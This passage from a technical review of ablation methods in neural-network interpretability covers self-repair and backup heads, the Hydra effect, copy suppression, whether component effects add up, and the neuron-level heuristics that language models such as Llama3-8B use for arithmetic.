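Other findings stay the same across ablation methods. *Function Induction and Task Generalization (2025)* studied a model that sees examples of addition with every answer one too high and learns to copy the pattern. When the researchers ablated a set of attention heads, the model's accuracy on the shifted answers fell to 0 and its accuracy on the normal ones rose to 100 per cent. This happened whether they replaced the heads' outputs with zeros, means or outputs from ordinary addition prompts, so the replacement value is unlikely to have caused the failure.

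*Conditional Co-Ablation (2026)* repeated a ranking of GPT-2 small's heads, replacing their outputs in turn with zeros, means, resampled outputs and random noise. Ranking by single ablations scored from 0.603 with zeros to 0.753 with means. When the replacement was random, the researchers drew it once for each head and reused it whether or not other heads were also ablated, much as Aghilar and colleagues did when measuring interactions.

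## How do self-repair and redundancy change what ablation shows?

Even with a good metric and a sensible replacement value, an ablation can understate how much a component matters, because the rest of the network may compensate for its removal. With redundancy, several components supply the same information in the intact network, so when one is ablated, later components still receive what they need and their outputs stay the same. With self-repair, later components' outputs change within the same run, and the change offsets part of the ablation's effect.

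Self-repair and redundancy can each give an ablation curve a flat or shallow stretch, followed by a steeper drop once the substitutes are gone. For example, three hypothetical networks might each have six heads and a logit difference of 6. In the additive network, each head adds 1. In the redundant network, all six heads copy the same number to the last position, and the later neurons that compute the answer need only one copy. In the self-repairing network, three main heads add 2 each and three spare heads initially add nothing. Ablating a main head makes its spare add 1.4, which is 70 per cent of the loss.

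| Heads removed | Additive | Redundant | Self-repairing, main heads first | Self-repairing, spares first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 5.4 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4.8 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 4.2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the self-repairing network, removing one main head lowers the logit difference by only 0.6, although that head supplies 2. The interaction between a main head and its spare is 0.6 + 0 − 2 = −1.4, and a negative interaction indicates substitutes. The same test would miss the substitutes in the redundant network. Removing any two of its heads leaves four copies, so every pair has an interaction of 0 in the intact network. All these flat stretches appear in the logit difference itself, unlike the apparent redundancy that an accuracy threshold creates.

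### Backup heads

Researchers first found self-repair in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the model's behaviour on this task to a circuit of 26 attention heads. The circuit ends in three name mover heads, which attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. Mean-ablating all three at once reduced the logit difference between the two names by only 5 per cent.

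They then searched the damaged network for heads that directly affected the output and called the eight strongest "backup name mover heads". In the intact network, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, one mainly copied John, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. Rushing and Nanda later reported that the backup heads also move names in more general text, so "backup" describes their role in this task but perhaps not in the network as a whole.

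The discovery showed that a circuit can match the network's performance and still leave out many of the components involved. If a network runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one, a researcher who finds either will think it is complete. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a completeness test: remove the same components from the circuit and from the whole network, and check that the two still perform alike. Their circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of them. But a greedy search, which picked heads one by one to make the gap as large as possible, found sets that left the two 3.09 logits apart, or 87 per cent of the intact logit difference, so the list of backups was probably incomplete.

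### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a much larger model, DeepMind's 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They ablated its layers one at a time and measured how each ablation changed the direct effect of every later layer on the model's top answer. In their examples, ablating one attention layer substantially increased the direct effect of attention layer 20, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect.

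Late MLPs compensated in a different way. In the intact network, many of them lowered the logit of the top answer, cancelling some of what attention had added. McGrath and colleagues call this erasure. After the attention layer was ablated, these MLPs lowered the logit less.

Erasure and takeover can both make the total effect of an ablation zero. Suppose the output is y = x + f, where x is the component to be ablated and f is everything that responds to it. With complete erasure, f = −x, so y is 0 whether or not x is ablated. With complete takeover, f is 0 while x is intact and supplies the missing value once x is ablated, so y again doesn't change. Before the ablation, x supplied the entire output under takeover but had no influence on it under erasure.

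To measure compensation, McGrath and colleagues summed the changes in direct effect across all layers after the ablated one. When they ablated attention layers in the middle of the network, this sum closely tracked the ablated layer's direct effect. The fit was best at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line explained 92 per cent of the variance. Later attention layers contributed more to the compensation when an early layer was ablated. By layer 23, almost all of it came from MLPs reducing the logit less than they normally do. Where compensation was strongest, the attention layers and MLPs together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

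### Copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained one form of erasure in a single attention head. The head, number 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, is one of two that lower the correct name's logit in the John-and-Mary task. On the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues estimated that this behaviour accounts for 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on a large sample of web text.

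Copy suppression leads to self-repair because a suppressing head opposes a word only while earlier components promote it. McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference rose. The two suppressing heads accounted for 39 per cent of the total rise.

When the name movers promote a name, suppressing heads attend to it more and backup heads attend to it less. Ablating the name movers therefore makes the suppressing heads lower the name's logit less and the backup heads copy the name more, and both changes raise the logit difference. It is still unclear what the backup heads detect. When the researchers passed on only the part of the name movers' change that was unrelated to the correct name's logit, most backup heads responded about as strongly as before.

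Heads that suppress predictions can also compensate for each other. If the layer 10 head is ablated, the overconfident prediction remains, and the other suppressing head, in layer 11, lowers it more. Ablation can therefore understate the importance of components that work against the answer as well as those that support it.

### Measuring self-repair in ordinary text

These studies used narrow tasks or removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda asked whether single heads are repaired in ordinary text, and they defined the quantity to be measured as

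self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit when a researcher ablates a head, and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. Resample ablation brings in an output from unrelated text, which usually has almost no direct effect on the correct token, so ΔDE is about minus the head's original direct effect. For the head that adds 0.5 but costs only 0.2 when removed, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A negative result for a head that supports the answer means that later components did worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage.

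They ablated every head of the language model Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data, and repeated the experiment on other models. To make sure they were measuring repair of something each head did, they also averaged the results over the 2 per cent of tokens where that head had its largest direct effect. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers, in models of several sizes and families.

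The repair was usually partial and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it was negligible, and on others it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head. For some heads, including one with a sizeable direct effect, the direct effect on a token had no clear relation to the loss from ablation. The curves for individual prompts could therefore look quite different from a smoothly declining average curve.

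### Normalisation and erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda even found repair after ablating heads in the last layer of Pythia models, where no attention head or MLP comes later. The only thing left to respond is the final normalisation, which divides the sum of all component outputs by a factor S proportional to its size. If S′ is the factor after ablation, then for such a head

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

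Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the network makes the sum smaller, so S′ is smaller than S and every remaining logit grows. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 and self-repair is 0.19. This kind of repair depends on the size of the remaining logit, so a head with a small direct effect on a confident prediction may appear to be completely repaired.

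Among the tokens where one head in the smaller Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, S/S′ was above 1 on 91 per cent under resample ablation, 99 per cent under mean ablation and 100 per cent under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head could raise the correct token's logit even where that head supported the token.

Normalisation restored about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication, because they had to cap each token's share between 0 and 100 per cent to keep extreme values from dominating the average. The rescaling multiplies all logits by the same factor, so it can enlarge a lead that survives the ablation but cannot restore one that the ablation has reversed. It therefore distorts a curve of logit differences much more than a curve of accuracy.

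Rushing and Nanda also traced erasure to individual neurons. If an earlier component adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the earlier component lowers the logit by only 0.3x. They ablated heads just before the final MLP and looked for the neurons whose direct effects rose most. In Pythia-160M, the top neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact run and lowered it less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the top neuron made up for at least 10 per cent of the ablated head's direct effect in more than 40 per cent of cases.

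The neurons involved in self-repair differ between prompts. For the head that Rushing and Nanda examined in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to self-repair on more than 16 per cent of tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly, and their changes largely cancelled. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

### Does the network respond to damage at all?

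Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) disagree in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, arguing that the opposition seen after an ablation is already present in the intact network and that removing a component only releases it. A single ablation cannot settle this, because it shows the network at only two points, intact and damaged. A component that switches on only when another is removed and one that always responds in proportion to its input could look the same at both points.

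They therefore varied the damage by degrees. Four language models judged statements as true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57 per cent of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to points on a scale λ, where 1 is the neuron's own value, −1 is its value on the partner statement, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict, and fitted

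contribution = own + γλ.

Units with a negative γ, called counterweights, support the verdict more as the core's signal weakens. Of the 81 later units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted contributions at two intermediate values, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

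The formula also covers a unit that looks idle in the intact network. If own is 1 and γ is −1, the unit contributes 0 in the intact network, 1 when the core's signal is at the midpoint, and 2 when the signal is reversed. The unit follows the same rule in all three cases, although it would look like an emergency backup.

This account also explains why ablation methods disagree about the amount of repair. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to the average, 2, puts λ at 0. Setting it to zero puts λ at −2, past the value for the false statement. Zero ablation therefore removes the signal and injects the opposite one, so whatever opposes the core moves further in response than it does under mean ablation.

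Ahmad and colleagues make a good case that some compensation needs no special backup mechanism, but their claim that self-repair has one explanation goes further than their evidence. They studied one task at one token position, and chose the units because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. On the John-and-Mary task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, all as counterweights. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's figure, but the two may not be comparable, because swapping a neuron's value need not shrink the final sum as deleting a head's output does.

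In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) also found opposition in ordinary runs. They compared the outputs of neighbouring layers in seven families of language models. In five families, each layer partly reversed what the previous layer had written, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring outputs was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

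As they scaled a layer's output up or down, the next layer's opposition to it rose or fell almost linearly. When they removed the output altogether, the similarity became positive in some layers, especially early ones, so the next layer wrote some of what was missing. They caution that a separate mechanism may cause this last response, and that removal puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use.

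### Why would a network repair itself?

Nobody ablates heads in normal use, so robustness to ablation seems to waste capacity. Wang and colleagues suggested that it comes from dropout, which randomly switches off some activations at each training step and so favors networks that work without them. But McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained without dropout. This is good evidence that dropout is not necessary for such robustness.

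Dropout might still strengthen some kinds of repair. McDougall and colleagues found that copy suppression was weaker in Pythia models, which trained without dropout, than in GPT-2. That difference may not be due to dropout, because GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the output, while Pythia uses two. Patrawala and colleagues found the reverse pattern for corrections between layers, which were absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, and suggested dropout as a possible reason.

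McGrath and colleagues instead conjecture that training may occasionally break a component by accident, a "natural dropout" that would favour networks able to tolerate the loss. None of the later experiments tests this directly.

Rushing and Nanda favor the idea that each layer refines a rough estimate of the answer in its input, much as Greff and colleagues proposed for residual networks. Several heads may then be able to make the same refinement. The earliest one makes it and in effect adds a signal that it is done, so a later head acts only if that signal is missing. In support, they found a head in GPT-2 medium whose direct effect shrank in proportion to how much of its own output they added to its input. When they gave the backup heads the input that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads began to move names. But heads that do more basic work, such as copying information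 from the previous token, did not seem to be repaired, so the idea probably applies to only some of the network.

Repair may also be a by-product of mechanisms that are useful for other reasons. Suppressing a word that earlier layers promote too strongly improves predictions in normal use, and normalisation was not designed to compensate for missing components. Robustness can also appear without training for it. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers only on clean number sequences, and the models could still give the right answer when part of the input was corrupted. Garg and Beck consider this a separate problem from recovery after ablation.

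The amount of repair can change with further training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that repair of one name mover grew steadily as researchers fine-tuned a model on the John-and-Mary task, until the pattern changed abruptly.

### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to ablate a component while holding every later component at its intact value, which leaves only the direct effect. In the imaginary self-repairing network, this would give each main head its correct effect of 2. But it also removes the legitimate effects a component has through later ones. In network B, the writer w adds nothing to the answer directly, so freezing the readers would make w look useless even though it is the most important component.

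Less drastic versions freeze only part of the network. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the normalisation factor and avoiding zero ablation, which removes one source of repair but leaves erasure and backup heads in place. They also recommend path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to find their circuit. It changes a component's output only along routes the researcher chooses, such as the direct route to the logits, so the results apply only to those routes.

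Another approach is to ablate the substitutes along with the original. Ahmad and colleagues describe a recent method by Gong and co-authors that removes the main components first and then measures how much more each remaining component matters. This would find the three spares in the imaginary network, since their importance rises from 0 to 1.4. The method depends on choosing the right components to remove first, and in the redundant network nothing changes until five of the six copies are gone. Removing many components also pushes the network further from the states that occurred in training, so some of the extra loss may come from the unfamiliar state rather than from the missing contributions.

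Rushing and Nanda are not very worried that self-repair will disrupt the search for circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, so partial repair will seldom hide them, although it may cause borderline ones to be wrongly excluded. Repair can distort ablation curves more because they depend on ranking. If a researcher ranks components by the loss from removing each alone, repair lowers the rank of those with good backups. The start of the curve then shows which components the network cannot replace, and these may differ from the ones it normally uses.

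It also helps to compare direct and total effects by plotting the summed direct effects of the removed components, measured in the intact network, beside the actual loss along the curve. After the three main heads of the imaginary network are removed, the direct effects sum to 6 but the loss is only 1.8, so the shallow slope cannot mean that the heads contributed little.

However, the gap shows only the net result. If one later component loses 0.3 because it needed the ablated head and another gains 0.3 to make up for it, measured self-repair is zero. We also learn little from the comparison about components that work mainly by supplying information to others. McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether the layer that took over in their model restored only the lost logit or also the information that the ablated layer had supplied to later layers. They expected that finding out would require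 experiments with several ablations at once.

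## Do the contributions of components in trained networks add up?

If a network were exactly additive, the loss from removing any set of components would equal the sum of the losses from removing each one alone. Trained networks come close to this in some experiments and fall far short in others. The result depends largely on how many components researchers remove and on whether those components work side by side, feed into one another or do the same job.

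### Predicting random ablations with a linear model

The strongest evidence for additivity comes from Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. They gave each component a score and added up the scores of the surviving components to predict how a damaged network would respond to an input:

predicted margin = b + Σ wᵢ, summed over the surviving components i.

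The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, b is a constant, and wᵢ is the score of component i for one particular image. To find the scores, they set the weights of a random 5 or 10 per cent of the components to zero and recorded the margin. They did this many thousands of times per image and fitted the scores by linear regression.

| Network | Component | Number of components | Removed each time | Random sets per image |
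|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, a small residual network | filter | 2,306 | 10% (about 231) | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50, a larger one | filter | 22,720 | 5% (1,136) | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16, a transformer for images | row of a weight matrix | 82,944 | 5% (about 4,147) | 200,000 |

Shah and colleagues then removed new random sets of components and compared the actual margins with the predicted ones. The two were highly correlated in all three networks, and they report accurate predictions for language models too. They note that there was no obvious reason to expect this, since the components of such networks interact in highly nonlinear ways.

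They also scored each component by the effect of removing it alone. In an exactly additive network, these scores would perfectly predict the effect of every joint ablation. In all three image networks, they predicted less accurately than the regression scores at every share of components tested. The effect of removing a component must therefore depend partly on which others are missing.

High correlation is also weaker evidence of additivity than it looks. In the imaginary network B, all twenty readers depend on the writer w. Suppose each of the 21 components survives independently with probability 0.9. The best linear fit gives w a score of 9 and each reader a score of 0.45, and it explains 99.5 per cent of the variation in the logit difference, although the network has a complete bottleneck. The fit is good because most of the variation comes from whether w survives, which a single score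 can capture.

The same fit fails badly when the damage is much greater. With every component removed, it predicts a logit difference of −8.1, but the true value is 0. The scores also add up to 18, although the intact network's logit difference is only 10. The scores themselves are therefore worth examining, as well as how well they predict. One score twenty times as large as the others would suggest a bottleneck.

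Shah and colleagues also used their scores to choose which components to ablate, for example to correct a classifier's mistakes or make it forget one class, and they report success on five such editing tasks. This adds to the evidence for additivity, because components chosen for their effect could easily be more closely related than components chosen at random.

### Factual recall as a sum of contributions

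Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, argue that language models recall facts additively. They mainly studied Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They found four sources of support for "Italy":

- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise the logits of facts about it, such as Italy and Rome.
- Relation heads attend to "country" and raise the logits of many countries.
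- Mixed heads attend to both and do some of each.
- MLPs also raise the logits of many countries.

Suppose the subject heads add 2 to Italy and Rome, and the relation heads add 2 to Italy and Spain. Italy gets the highest total, 4, although neither group could have picked it out alone. The groups also seem to work separately, since some subject heads still promote "basketball" when the question is which country Michael Jordan is from.

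Chughtai and colleagues call components "additive" when each adds directly to the correct answer's logit, they differ in which other answers they favour, and together they favour the correct one. This definition concerns direct effects, which add up in any transformer apart from normalisation, and not the losses from removing components together. They find that support for the correct answer comes from several different sources, none sufficient on its own. This does not show whether the total effects of ablating those sources would add up.

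There is reason to doubt that component contributions add up under ablation. Earlier work that Chughtai and colleagues build on found that early MLPs look up facts about the subject and store them at its last token. The subject and mixed heads read those facts. Ablating the early MLPs should therefore weaken both groups of heads, even though the heads' outputs add up at the end.

The study also identifies a drawback of measuring logit difference. If the rival answer is Spain, the relation heads raise both logits by about the same amount, so they seem to contribute nothing. Chughtai and colleagues make the same criticism of research on the John-and-Mary task, where comparing two names leaves out whatever made the model expect a name at all. Contributions can add up neatly on this measure partly because it excludes some of them.

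### Four heads that cost more together than apart

In Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, the test is a direct comparison of single and joint ablations. The network is a transformer with 51 million parameters and 128 attention heads, trained on simple stories. Some of the training texts contained a secret code word and later asked for it. By following how varied each head's output became during training, Xu picked out four heads in the first layer and then zeroed them, first separately and then together. These are the results after 4,000 training steps:

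| Heads removed | Accuracy | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | – |
| Head 3 | 0.831 | 0.012 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 | 0.036 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 | 0.071 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 | 0.247 |
| Sum of the four single losses | – | 0.366 |
| All four together | 0.151 | 0.692 |

The joint loss is nearly twice the sum of the single losses. This negative interaction (the sum minus the joint loss is −0.326) suggests that the heads can partly compensate for one another. Removing four other heads from the same layer left accuracy at 0.847, so the damage was specific to the original four.

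However, accuracy is a thresholded measure, so it can make an additive network look redundant. Converting accuracy to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), gives a rough check. An additive network's losses add up on this scale if each removal lowers the lead by the same amount on every prompt and the leads follow a logistic distribution. After conversion, the single losses sum to 2.09 and the joint loss is 3.41, so the interaction is still clearly negative. The threshold probably explains only part of the excess, but measuring the leads directly in logits would be a better test.

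Xu also concludes that no single head is sufficient, but removing one head at a time cannot show this because it tests whether the network needs that head. Testing sufficiency would require keeping one of the four heads and removing the other three. The exact accuracies are also somewhat uncertain, because a figure caption in the same paper gives about 0.96 before the joint ablation and 0.20 after it at this checkpoint.

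At step 800, removing the four heads lowered accuracy from 0.982 to 0.396, so the network kept 40 per cent of its accuracy, compared with 18 per cent at step 4,000. Removing the layer's other twelve heads as well lowered accuracy further at step 800, to 0.135, but made little difference at step 4,000, where it fell from 0.151 to 0.129. The other heads apparently gave some support at step 800 that was almost gone by step 4,000. Xu reports single removals only for step 4,000, so the interactions at the two checkpoints cannot be compared.

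### Induction heads and the heads that feed them

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. It relies on previous-token heads in earlier layers, which record at each position which token came before. Because the two kinds of head work in series, the performance lost by ablating each kind separately should add up to more than the performance lost by ablating both together.

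Xu's results for Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, fit this prediction. On a copying test, removing three induction heads lowered accuracy from 4.05 to 0.25 per cent, and removing eight previous-token heads lowered it to zero. The separate losses sum to 7.85 percentage points, but removing both sets together could lower accuracy by at most 4.05 points, so the interaction is at least +3.8 points.

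This is weak evidence on its own because the starting accuracy was low, and even an additive network could lose its few correct answers after either removal. Random ablation also gave odd results. Removing one random set of eleven heads raised accuracy from about 4 to 36 per cent, while removing eight other random sets gave an average of 8 per cent.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) used a measure that does not depend on a threshold. The models read 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The first block is unpredictable, but a model can predict the second by copying, so Wang measures copying by the fall in loss from the first block to the second, called the induction gain.

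Mean-ablating the five heads that behaved most like induction heads removed between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent of the gain, depending on the model. The highest figure, for GPT-Neo-125M, is uninformative because ablating random sets of 32 heads typically removed at least 63.5 per cent of that model's gain. Ablating the five heads removed 60.8 per cent of the gain in GPT-2 small and 3.6 per cent in GPT-2 large. Part of this gap may reflect size, since five heads are 3.5 per cent of GPT-2 small's 144 heads but 0.7 per cent of GPT-2 large's 720.

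Wang also grouped each model's heads by how closely their weights connected them, and studied the group that contained most of the induction heads. The next table shows how much of the gain disappeared after removing the group's induction heads, its other heads, or both. The last column gives the interaction between the two parts.

| Model | Induction heads in the group | Other heads in the group | Whole group | Interaction, in points |
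|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | +39.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | −13.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 1.0% | 102.0% | 108.5% | −5.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 18.5% | 92.1% | 86.2% | +24.4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 35.7% | 96.9% | 97.1% | +35.5 |

Figures above 100 per cent mean that the model did worse on the repeated block than on the first. In GPT-2 large, the group contains a quarter of all heads, and even random sets of that size removed more than 20 per cent of the gain, so the figures for that model are weaker evidence about induction in particular.

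For GPT-2 small, Wang split the group further. Removing its main previous-token head reduced the gain by 1.9 per cent, removing the other 24 heads reduced it by 13.5 per cent, and removing all 25 reduced it by 72.9 per cent. The interaction between the previous-token head and the other 24 is therefore −57.5 points, while the interaction between those 25 heads and the five induction heads is +39.0 points. Most likely, the supporting heads can largely replace one another, but the induction heads need at least some of them.

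The losses for the group's three parts, taken separately, sum to 76.2 per cent, compared with 94.7 for the whole group, so the net interaction is only −18.5 points. This net figure combines strong redundancy among the supporting heads with strong dependence between them and the induction heads, so Wang's interpretation of the shortfall as a sign of redundancy is only partly right.

The positive interaction is the more secure of the two. The induction gain is a difference of losses, and loss is biased towards negative interactions. That bias cannot produce a positive interaction between components that all support the right answer.

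### Interactions between layers

Measuring performance in logits avoids these distortions but does not guarantee additivity. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) studies five small transformers that perform a lookup task whose rule depends on a marker in the prompt. Each has four layers and no final normalisation, so its logit difference is exactly the sum of its components' direct contributions. If the drops in logit difference from ablating components do not add up, later components must be responding to the removal of earlier ones.

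Khemais edited the weights of heads and MLPs to delete the parts of their outputs that best distinguished pairs of prompts. The experiment covered 18 combinations of components from two or more layers, with 80 pairs of prompts for each, or 1,440 measurements in all. The baseline prediction was that deleting each part would remove only its direct contribution. The actual logit difference typically differed from this prediction by 0.30.

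That error has two sources. The first is the response of the rest of the network when a researcher edits each layer separately, which had a median size of 0.31 logits. The second arises only when different layers are edited together, and it had a median size of 0.59 logits. The two often partly cancelled, so the total error could be smaller than the second source alone. For one pair of heads, the first source had a median size of 3.85 logits, but the total error was only 0.11. A joint ablation can therefore come close to the sum of direct contributions even when the components affect one another strongly.

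For edits to two layers, the second source is the interaction itself, and Khemais derives an exact expression for it. Let H(t₁, t₂) be the logit difference when a researcher applies a fraction t₁ of the edit to the earlier layer and a fraction t₂ of the edit to the later one. Then

interaction = H(1, 1) − H(1, 0) − H(0, 1) + H(0, 0) = ∫∫ ∂²H/∂t₁∂t₂ dt₁ dt₂,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. If the earlier edit never changes how strongly the logit difference responds to the later one, the integrand is zero and the losses add up. The influence runs only forwards, because an earlier layer's output changes what a later layer reads, while a later layer cannot affect an earlier one.

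Attention makes this influence hard to predict. When one token's vector changes, a head copies different content from that token and may also shift its attention towards or away from it. Khemais derived an upper limit on a head's combined response and tested it at 12 places in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. No measured response exceeded the limit, but the limit was 12 to 111 times as large as the response. It also covers only one layer at a time, so researchers cannot yet use it to estimate the size of interactions between distant layers. Khemais looked for a simple rule to predict the sign of the interaction but found none.

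Khemais ran a small test in the same language model on the John-and-Mary task, zeroing one head and one MLP, separately and together, for three pairs of names. The joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by 7, 12 and 33 per cent of their combined size. These are only three measurements in one model, but they suggest that in a pretrained network, too, the errors from adding separate effects can range from minor to substantial.

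### When the sum is a good guide

The number of components removed matters because the number of pairs grows much faster. Suppose removing any one component costs ℓ, any two components have an interaction I, and larger groups add nothing further. Removing k components then costs

kℓ − [k(k − 1)/2] × I.

With ℓ = 0.1 and I = −0.002, removing ten components gives a loss of 1.09, compared with 1 if the single losses simply added up. Removing 100 gives a loss of 19.9 instead of 10. Interactions too small to notice in any one pair can therefore double the total loss when many components are removed, provided that most pairs interact in the same direction. If some interactions are positive and others negative, they will largely cancel.

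This probably helps explain why Shah and colleagues could remove thousands of components and still predict the result, while Xu's sum failed after four. Most pairs in a random set are largely unrelated. Xu picked four heads that appeared to do the same job, and Wang picked a group of heads with closely connected weights. Researchers who study the mechanism behind a task usually choose components this way, so they should expect larger interactions than random ablation would suggest.

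The contributions of components that work in parallel come closest to adding up. Neurons in the last MLP of a transformer do not receive one another's outputs, so the changes in logits from ablating each of them add up, apart from the effect of normalisation. The effects of ablating parallel heads in a middle layer may not add up, because later components receive the outputs of all the heads and may respond to the combination.

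Regression scores also partly reflect interactions between components. A component's score is its average effect in networks that have lost 5 or 10 per cent of their parts, and this average changes with the amount of damage if components interact. In network B, when the chance of survival drops from 90 to 50 per cent, the score of w falls from 9 to 5 and each reader's score falls from 0.45 to 0.25. In the additive network A, every score stays at 0.5. Comparing scores fitted at two levels of damage would therefore test additivity without measuring pairs, and would be more informative than a high correlation at either level.

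## What has ablation shown about arithmetic in language models?

Researchers have looked most closely for a bag of heuristics in arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on prompts that joined two numbers with one of the four basic operators, such as "226 − 68 =". They gave the models no worked examples or extra training, and used only numbers and answers that each fit in one token. To find the parts responsible for correct answers, they used only prompts that the model answered correctly. The results for GPT-J, which solves 23 per cent of the addition prompts, therefore describe its successes and not its usual behaviour.

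### The circuit for 226 − 68

They searched by resample ablation, which they call activation patching. They replaced the output of one attention head or MLP at a time, at one position in the prompt, with its output from a random prompt such as "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38. The effect of the replacement was

E = ½ × [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ],

where P is a probability before the replacement and P\* the probability after it. A component scores high if the swap makes 38 more likely or 158 less likely.

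In Llama3-8B, most MLPs mattered for arithmetic but very few heads did. In "226−68", the first MLP acts on each token separately, and its neurons respond to features of single numbers. One activates for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and a third for numbers that end in 8. Three heads then each carry one of the tokens to the last position, where the MLPs from layer 16 onwards produce the answer. Linear probes could read the answer only at the last position and only from layer 16.

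To test this circuit, they mean-ablated everything outside it. They divided the correct answer's logit by the highest logit of any token, then rescaled this ratio so that the fully ablated network scores 0 and the intact network scores 1. This score, the circuit's faithfulness, averaged 0.96. With all the MLPs kept, six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20 heads and reached only 0.90.

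A circuit can have a faithfulness of 0.96 and an accuracy of zero. If the fully ablated network's unscaled score is 0.5, a circuit with an unscaled score of 0.98 on every prompt has a faithfulness of 0.96. But any unscaled score below 1 means that some other token has a higher logit than the correct one, so this circuit gets every prompt wrong.

### Two hundred neurons per layer

Nikankin and colleagues next patched the neurons of the later MLPs one at a time. For each operator, the 200 most important neurons in each layer, about 1.5 per cent of the layer, were enough for high faithfulness when the rest were mean-ablated. This came to 3,200 neurons over 16 layers. Of all the neurons in any two operators' sets, about 54 per cent were in both.

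To see what each neuron does, the researchers recorded its activation for every pair of numbers up to 300 and checked which answers its output promotes. For "226 − 68 =", the active neurons include one for results between 150 and 180, one for results that end in 8, and one for second numbers that leave a remainder between 5 and 25 when divided by 50, as 68 does. The first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178. A rule for results with a 5 in the tens place would single out 158, and the researchers also found that rule among addition neurons.

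They sorted the neurons into five types of rule: ranges, remainders, digit patterns, identical operands and, for division, small sets of unrelated results. A program compared the prompts that a rule covers with the prompts on which the neuron was most active, and assigned the rule if the two lists overlapped by at least 60 per cent. It labelled 91 per cent of the top neurons.

That figure depends on which rules are on the list. The researchers' list included ranges of many widths and eleven divisors. They had no independent record of the correct labels, so they chose the 60 per cent threshold by inspecting errors by hand. In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) applied the same procedure to 320 addition neurons in Llama3-8B, using only rules for the digits of the result, and could label only 66 of them, about 20 per cent.

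### Removing one rule at a time

Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation experiments on the labelled neurons. In the first, they took each rule in turn and set all the neurons that follow it to zero. They then tested the model on 100 prompts that the rule covers and 100 that it does not. These are the average accuracies over all the rules for each operator in Llama3-8B:

| Operator | Prompts the rule covers | Other prompts | Difference |
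|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Subtraction | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| Multiplication | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Division | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.13 |

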